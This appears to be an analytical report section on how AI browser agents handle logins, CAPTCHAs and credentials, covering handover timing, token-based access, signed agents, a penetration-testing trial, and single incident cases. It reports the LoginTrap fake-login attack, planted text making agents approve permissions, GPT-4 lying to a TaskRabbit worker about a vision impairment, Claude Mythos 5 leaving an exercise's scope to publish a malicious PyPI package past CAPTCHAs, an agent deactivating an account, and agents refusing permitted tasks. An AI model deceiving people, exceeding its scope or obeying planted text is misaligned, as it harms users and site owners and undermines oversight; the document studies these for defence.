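Suppose a job takes an agent 40 minutes and includes one CAPTCHA that a person solves in 20 seconds. If the person is watching, the job takes 40 minutes and 20 seconds. If they check for requests every half hour, they arrive after 15 minutes on average, and the job takes about 55 minutes. If the agent starts at 11 p.m., reaches the CAPTCHA at 11:10 and waits until the person comes back at 8 a.m., it finishes at about 8:30, nine and a half hours after it started.

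Waiting can also create more work. If a one-time code expires or the website logs the user out, the agent needs another handover to get back to where it was. But the handovers take little of the person's time. One person could handle a CAPTCHA for each of 100 such jobs in about 33 minutes, provided the requests didn't all arrive at once.

Moving the handover to the start helps. In *FORGETMENOT*, the researchers had 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes, to log in by hand and complete any CAPTCHA and second factor. The software then saved the session cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a logged-in browser, and ran the rest of the study unattended. This suits tasks whose logins the user can predict, but it doesn't help when a site requires another code before a payment or when the session ends halfway through. Ramesh and colleagues had to record their logins for replay partly because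 some sites logged their accounts out between runs.

### How a rule looks like a failure

Developers set different rules for logins. Claude Code hands login pages in Chrome to the user, OpenAI's guide allows a login that the user has approved in advance, and Comet refused every login in the live tests.

An example shows how such rules affect a benchmark score. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can complete 90% of logins whether or not the page includes a CAPTCHA, and that a fifth of login pages include one.

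| Rule | Person available? | Logins completed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on every page | No | 90% |
| Stop at CAPTCHAs | No | 72% |
| Stop at every login | No | 0% |
| Stop at every login | Yes, and completes 95% | 95% |

Every row uses the same model. A reader who saw only the third score would conclude that the model couldn't log in, and one who saw only the fourth might credit it with work that a person did.

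Piao and colleagues make a version of this mistake when they list password entry as an "absolute failure" with a rate of 100%. The agent failed because the system's design withheld the password, and their results table rightly leaves its password score blank. The 36% failure rate on CAPTCHAs in the same study does seem to measure ability, or at least ability and trust together.

Researchers can avoid the confusion by recording a handover as its own outcome, separate from success and failure. Skyvern makes a similar distinction when Google's sign-in detects a bot, counting the failed login against the infrastructure rather than the agent. This is sensible, though Skyvern also sells browser infrastructure and so has an interest in customers seeing it as a separate problem.

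### Access without the login page

An agent can sometimes get access without going through a page built for people. With OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegated access, an employee could log in to the expense system herself and see a list of what the agent is asking for, such as permission to read receipts. If she approves, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The agent never learns her password, and she doesn't have to repeat the second factor each time. The service can limit the token to certain actions, let it expire after an hour, or cancel it.

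A token must still be kept secret, because anyone who copies an ordinary one can use it from another machine. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends short-lived tokens tied to a single task. *Agent Authenticator* proposes binding an agent's credentials to hardware. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) gives the agent no token. The agent instead asks a trusted program on the same computer for a specific action, and that program checks the request against its rules and uses the secret on the agent's behalf. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

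Common practice lags far behind these designs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, finds that agent software still has no standard methods for handling secrets. According to *Agent Authenticator*, coding agents usually inherit whatever keys and tokens are on the developer's computer, many of which allow much more than the task requires.

Delegated access also depends on what the service lets agents connect to. Some services offer an application programming interface (API), through which a program exchanges structured data with the site without using its web pages. A newer standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gives agents a common way to connect to such tools and has its own rules for authorisation. But each service decides which functions to offer, and an agent that needs a missing function has to log in through the website. *FORGETMENOT* had to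 automate web pages because the services' APIs didn't include the feature it studied, long-term memory. *WebSP-Eval* could use official APIs to change whether a GitHub or Hugging Face project was public, but had to record clicks for most other settings.

### Signed agents and a check that needs a phone

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove which company operates it. As ice-ice-bear (2026) explains on a personal blog, the agent adds a cryptographic signature to every request, and the website checks the signature against a public directory of keys. The site can then treat a known company's agent differently from an anonymous script, even if both run in the same kind of browser.

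The signature identifies the operator, but it doesn't show that a particular user authorised the visit or that the agent will behave well. The agent still has to log in, and a site could recognise the signature and block the agent anyway.

Adoption is still early. @IT reports that Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, is promoting the system together with Cloudflare. The blog adds the bot-detection company DataDome and says that payment schemes from Visa and Mastercard build on the standard, which it describes as young. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced in April 2026 that Google was integrating with it too. Support from large companies matters because their services control access to many websites, but these announcements don't show how many sites let signed agents in.

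Google's new service lets website owners set rules that allow or block agents according to identity, type of automation and risk score. If a visit looks suspicious, owners can also require a human check, in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone. Google calls this check "AI-resistant" and says it will make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile. The check also forces legitimate agents to hand over to a person, whatever rules their developers have set.

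Zhen doesn't report how often the phone check stops agents or how often people fail it. Google describes the check on its support page as an experimental preview and offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. As long as those alternatives remain, an agent needs to solve only the easiest of them to get through. The check also requires Android phones to have a recent version of Google Play services, which, as heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* points out, is a problem for people who use versions of Android without Google's software.

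Web Bot Auth could let a website knowingly accept an agent, while the phone check tries to make sure that a person is present. A shop might reasonably use Web Bot Auth for browsing and the phone check for a risky order.

### Luring agents into false logins

The user wanted every login described so far. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a malicious page could persuade an agent to log in when its task didn't require it. They cloned 80 real web pages and added a pop-up, worded to fit the page, that told visitors to log in to continue. Its button led to a fake login page that asked for personal information. The attacker didn't know the agent's task or which model it used.

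The agents received 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as comparing products, along with invented personal details about the user. When run in Browser Use with four different models, they clicked the false login button in 93% of all tasks on average and entered the details in 86% of all tasks.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini and Claude were the most likely to finish the false login once they had started it. Guo and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on agents that tend to finish their tasks, because they treat the login as one more step. This is plausible, and is a reason not to assume that more capable agents will be safer. When the researchers kept GPT-4o and changed the agent software, the attack's success rate ranged from 68% to 89%. Warnings in the agent's instructions and checks on its actions reduced the leaks but didn't end them.

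The setting favoured the attacker in some ways. Every agent visited a malicious page, so the 86% isn't the chance of a leak during ordinary browsing. The agents also had the personal details in their instructions, and nothing prevented them from typing those details into any form. The study had no human comparison and doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Even so, an attack that succeeds this often without knowing the user's task is a serious problem.

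A password manager would help with part of this problem, since it normally offers a password only at the web address where the user saved it. A cloned page at a different address wouldn't get the password, however convincing it looked to the model. Guo and colleagues didn't test this setup, and it wouldn't protect details such as a home address that the agent needs for its work.

### Should an agent hold the password?

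The main argument for giving agents credentials is that the alternatives have drawbacks. Many sites have no suitable API, and waiting for a user to log in can stop an overnight job for hours. If the user has to log in at every site, there may be little point in delegating the work. Having a person log in doesn't guarantee safety either, because people also fall for fake login pages.

However, an agent reads untrusted text as part of its job, and some of that text may be written to manipulate it. It also acts quickly, often with nobody checking each step. A human assistant trusted with a password can be expected to notice something odd if a shopping page suddenly asks for personal information, but the agents in *LoginTrap* mostly didn't treat such requests as suspicious.

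A model can't reveal a password that never enters its input, but an agent that is already logged in can still do something destructive. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes this distinction between leaking a secret and misusing the access it provides. In *WebSP-Eval*, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when the task was to sign out, which a password vault would not have prevented.

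Delegated access has a similar weakness if the agent can approve its own permissions. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text planted in a page can make browser agents authorise access not mentioned in the task. The user should therefore give approval, on a screen the agent doesn't control.

On balance, the evidence supports giving agents narrow access instead of general-purpose passwords. For the expense system, that could mean a token that expires the same day and lets the agent read receipts and draft a claim but not submit it. Where a site offers only password login, a separate account with few rights is safer than the employee's own, and using a program that fills in the password only at the correct address is safer than putting it in the prompt. A person would still have to approve the submission, but could do so when the draft was ready instead of staying available throughout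 the job.

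## Trials beside human security experts, and records of single cases

Security testers encounter terminals, graphical consoles and login pages in the same job, so their work is useful for comparing the barriers. In a 2025 trial on a real network, an agent that worked only through text outscored nine of ten professionals, but it missed a flaw that most of them found behind a remote screen. Some of the best-known evidence on CAPTCHAs comes from single cases, and two from 2026 seem to conflict. Claude Mythos 5 took hundreds of actions trying to register an account, while GPT-6 Astra reportedly cleared all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA-style game.

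### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

Penetration testers look for security flaws by trying to break into systems with the owner's permission. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test the computer science networks of a large university, which have about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with security tools, and had up to ten hours to work.

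The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to other agents that work in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Every valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 to 8, and for complexity:

```text
exploited:      complexity = difficulty of finding + difficulty of exploiting
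only confirmed: complexity = difficulty of finding − 0.2 × difficulty of exploiting
```

These are some of the results:

| Participant | Valid findings | Share of submissions valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
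| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its rank doesn't depend much on how the researchers combined the two. But each version ran only once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. The university's IT staff also knew about the trial and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The trial is good evidence that ARTEMIS could compete with capable professionals, but it might not come second if the trial were repeated.

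GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, an agent from earlier security research. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, the two combinations scored almost the same, 48.6% and 45.9%. Competition scores would not have predicted the first gap, because a competition challenge usually involves a single machine, while a tester on a large network has to decide where to look and keep track of many leads.

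Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, scored zero because they refused the task, as Comet did at the login pages. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models and never refused.

### A flaw behind a remote screen

A TinyPilot is a small device that lets someone view and control another computer through a web page. On the university's network, some of these pages required no password, so any visitor could operate the connected Windows machine. Lin and colleagues report that 80% of the ten professionals found this flaw. Their list of findings seems to show it for only seven, although some titles are too vague to be sure, and the top-ranked professional doesn't appear to be among them.

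ARTEMIS missed it. Lin and colleagues attribute this largely to the agent's inability to use a browser's graphical interface, a limit that came from its design. The supervising model had 15 tools, for jobs such as starting other agents, taking notes and searching the web, but none of them could control a mouse. The agents under it were modified copies of Codex, which works through a terminal. They used the same kind of virtual machine that the professionals reached through a remote desktop, so a screen was available, but the harness didn't connect the models to it.

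Another explanation is that ARTEMIS stopped investigating too early. It found the TinyPilot page, searched online for known flaws in that version, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. A professional who stopped at the same point would also have missed the serious flaw.

A follow-up experiment helps separate the two explanations. Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. According to the paper's text, ARTEMIS found the TinyPilot flaw with medium and high hints, but the results table shows success with medium hints and with only the machine named, and failure with the most detailed hints. ARTEMIS had one attempt at each level, so much of the pattern may be due to chance.

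ARTEMIS could find the flaw without a mouse, presumably because noticing a missing password prompt doesn't require clicking. Lin and colleagues conclude from the four flaws that ARTEMIS's bottleneck was recognising vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them. The lack of graphical control probably made this flaw harder, but not impossible, to recognise.

The flaw that ARTEMIS missed was worth 10 points, with 8 for being critical, 1 for being easy to find and 1 for being easy to exploit. Adding 10 points to the score of either ARTEMIS version would not change its rank.

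### When a terminal works better

In one case from the same trial, using the command line was an advantage. Six professionals found a flaw in an iDRAC, a controller built into Dell servers for managing them remotely. An older iDRAC on the network had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached it with a command-line program and exploited the flaw. The GPT-5 version earned 14 points for each of two iDRAC findings, more than the flaw it missed behind the TinyPilot was worth.

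Working from text also led to false reports. ARTEMIS claimed that default passwords had worked because the server answered "200 OK", the code for a page that loaded successfully. In fact the login had failed, and the server had returned ARTEMIS to the login page. A person would see the empty password box at once. An agent in a terminal could usually find it in the HTML too, so the error came partly from relying on the status code instead of reading the page.

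ARTEMIS used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Newer models are much better at operating a screen, as the OSWorld results showed, and Lin and colleagues expect computer-use agents to remove many of these problems. The trial also provides little evidence about compiled binaries, for which SRE-Bench is a better source. The trial's finding most likely to hold for newer models is that some targets are easier to reach through a terminal and others through a browser, so an agent with both should miss less than an agent with only one.

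### Claude Mythos 5 tries to register an account

Single cases have shaped opinion about agents and CAPTCHAs since 2023. That year, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described a safety test in which the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have a vision impairment.

A far more detailed record accompanies Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents. In April, Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise against a fictional company. A configuration error had left the exercise connected to the real internet, and the model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. It needed an account to do this.

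Capelouto (2026) wrote in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that a CAPTCHA had stumped the model. It did for long stretches of the attempt, but the model eventually registered and published.

The transcript runs to 1,022 pages. Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) and a report by Inc. Russia describe several different obstacles in it:

| Obstacle | What happened | Main cause |
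|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | The model couldn't settle on the shape or animal that didn't match | Ability |
| Slider | It failed a slider while trying to get a phone number | Unclear |
| New window | It had trouble recognising that a CAPTCHA had opened in a new window | Ability or harness |
| Deadlines | A puzzle expired, and so did the proof of a solved puzzle | Speed |
| Email and phone | It had no email address, and providers asked for a phone number | Missing access |

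Time limits make it harder to judge how well the model read the picture puzzles. According to Inc. Russia, the model worked so slowly that its hCaptcha token, which proves that a visitor has passed, expired before the model submitted the form. The website then returned a general error message. The model kept questioning its puzzle answers, although at least some may have been right. Counting every error message as a misread picture would make the model's vision look worse than it was.

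This is the token-lifetime problem described in the theory section, and better image recognition would solve it only if it also made the agent faster. The slider failure is just as ambiguous, because Mythos 5 may have misplaced the piece, or the service may have rejected a correct answer because of the browser or the path of the drag. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had little trouble with the simulated sliders in HLL.

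The model also lost track of its progress. Infobae reports that it kept repeating checks after reaching its goal and only later detected that they were unnecessary. Long transcripts make such mistakes more likely. At about action 870, the software replaced the earlier history with a shorter version. This may have removed details the model needed, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the repetition.

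### How long the barriers held

Published estimates of the time spent on CAPTCHAs differ widely. Inc. Russia reports about 150 pages, or 15% of the transcript. Infobae reports hundreds of pages and quotes data scientist Colin Fraser, who put the share at about 95% in a social-media post.

Fraser's figure is almost certainly an exaggeration. Anthropic's timeline numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881. The first 85 actions came before the search for an email account, and more than 400 came after the model had published the package, together making up 27% of the total. For CAPTCHAs to fill 95% of the transcript, those actions would have to fit into about 50 pages.

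Mythos 5 tried email providers from action 85 to action 300, then looked for a phone number until action 560. Together, the two searches took up a quarter of the session. Mythos 5 published the package at around action 1,395. That was about 1,310 actions after it first tried to get an email account, or 70% of the session.

Anthropic says the runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If every action took the same time, the barriers would have delayed the model by roughly 7 to 24 hours. This estimate covers every step of registration as well as the CAPTCHAs. The difference between 150 pages and "hundreds" may also depend on whether the reader counts account registration.

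A CAPTCHA that slows an agent down protects a website much better if someone is watching and can step in. The delay could have given a person time to do so here, but nobody did. Anthropic found the incident later, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts for signs of internet access.

### Ability, access and missing rules

Mythos 5 stalled partly because it was poor at several kinds of puzzle and slow at all of them, and partly because it had no email address or phone. The transcript can't show how much each problem contributed, because they occurred together and the model moved back and forth between them. hCaptcha may also have set harder puzzles because it classed the browser as suspicious.

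Anthropic ran the exercise without the cyber safeguards of its released models, so these did not stop the model. When Anthropic later applied the safeguards from three of those models to the transcript, all three sets triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. A customer's session would probably have ended long before the first CAPTCHA. Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions one at a time, would have denied 66% of the model's actions.

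To test whether a reminder would have helped, Anthropic also restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped. This rule was about which systems to attack, so the percentages don't apply directly to a rule about CAPTCHAs. But they are a good reason for developers to enforce a human handover in the harness instead of mentioning it once at the start of a long task.

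Press coverage paid a lot of attention to the model's tone. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*, highlighted an outburst in capital letters about the answers. Readers can't tell from the outburst whether the model had misread a picture or submitted a correct answer too late. The model's theory that the test might be deliberately broken was probably wrong.

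### GPT-6 Astra and a game with 48 levels

"I'm Not a Robot" is a free browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Its levels include distorted letters, look-alike photographs and traffic lights. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks* reports that on 8 September 2026 Sharif Shamim, a developer at OpenAI, posted that Astra had completed all 48 levels and received the game's "human certificate".

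Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, discussed this alongside the Mythos 5 case. He noted that none of the reports about Astra was official and found it hard to know what to believe. Readers of his blog had trouble with the game too. One couldn't get past level 4, which asked for squares containing a vegetable. Another replied that he had found the answer, carrot, onion and corn, by trial and error, and that players have to work out the rules of several levels.

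If the report is accurate, Astra can solve a wide range of visual puzzles, including some with unstated rules, and can use a web page well enough to enter the answers. That would be a clear improvement on the 2025 agents tested in *Open CaptchaWorld*, none of which solved more than 40% of its puzzles.

How impressive it is depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that the levels are equally hard and the attempts independent. With one attempt per level, an agent would need to solve each level 98.6% of the time to have an even chance of finishing:

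```text
0.986^48 ≈ 0.5
```

With five attempts per level, a success rate of only 60% would be enough:

```text
chance of passing one level = 1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99
chance of passing all 48    ≈ 0.99^48 ≈ 0.6
```

The reader who found the vegetables by trial and error was evidently allowed more than one attempt. An account of Astra's run would therefore need to include its failed attempts, the time it took, the harness and any help from a person. The result also comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, and people are more likely to post a successful run than a failed one.

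The game doesn't test trust. It protects no account, so it doesn't need to check the player's network address or browsing history, and it doesn't require a phone number. On a real website, Astra might also have faced a score-based check, although IBTimes Australia describes CAPTCHAs as a filter that Astra "walked through".

The two cases are therefore compatible. Astra may be better at puzzles than Mythos 5, but its situation was also easier because it didn't face the registration requirements that held up Mythos 5. To compare the models, a researcher would have to give both the game and the same registration page, with the same browser, time limit and number of attempts.

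### What one run can establish

A single success shows that something is possible under particular conditions but is a poor guide to how often it will happen. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 100%, and that range assumes that nobody chose the run because it succeeded.

Selection affects the Mythos 5 case in a different way. Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access to real systems, so an agent that failed a CAPTCHA and gave up would probably not have counted as an incident. The four incidents therefore can't show how often CAPTCHAs stop agents.

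A detailed transcript is most useful for finding causes of failure that a success rate doesn't show. A benchmark that recorded only whether each puzzle was solved would not have revealed the expired token or the unnoticed window. Engineers can act on such details, and researchers can design experiments to test them.

Even a striking event in a transcript may be a fluke. In another of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic model identified its target as a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from the same point and let it take up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. A reader with only the original transcript could reasonably have concluded that the model stops when it identifies a target as real.

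Reruns could also help explain the CAPTCHA failures. Researchers could start Mythos 5 many times on a copy of a registration page, with the normal deadline in some runs and a longer one in others, and with or without a working email account. If the longer deadline eliminated most failures, the model's main problem was speed, but if it kept choosing the wrong pictures, the problem was vision.
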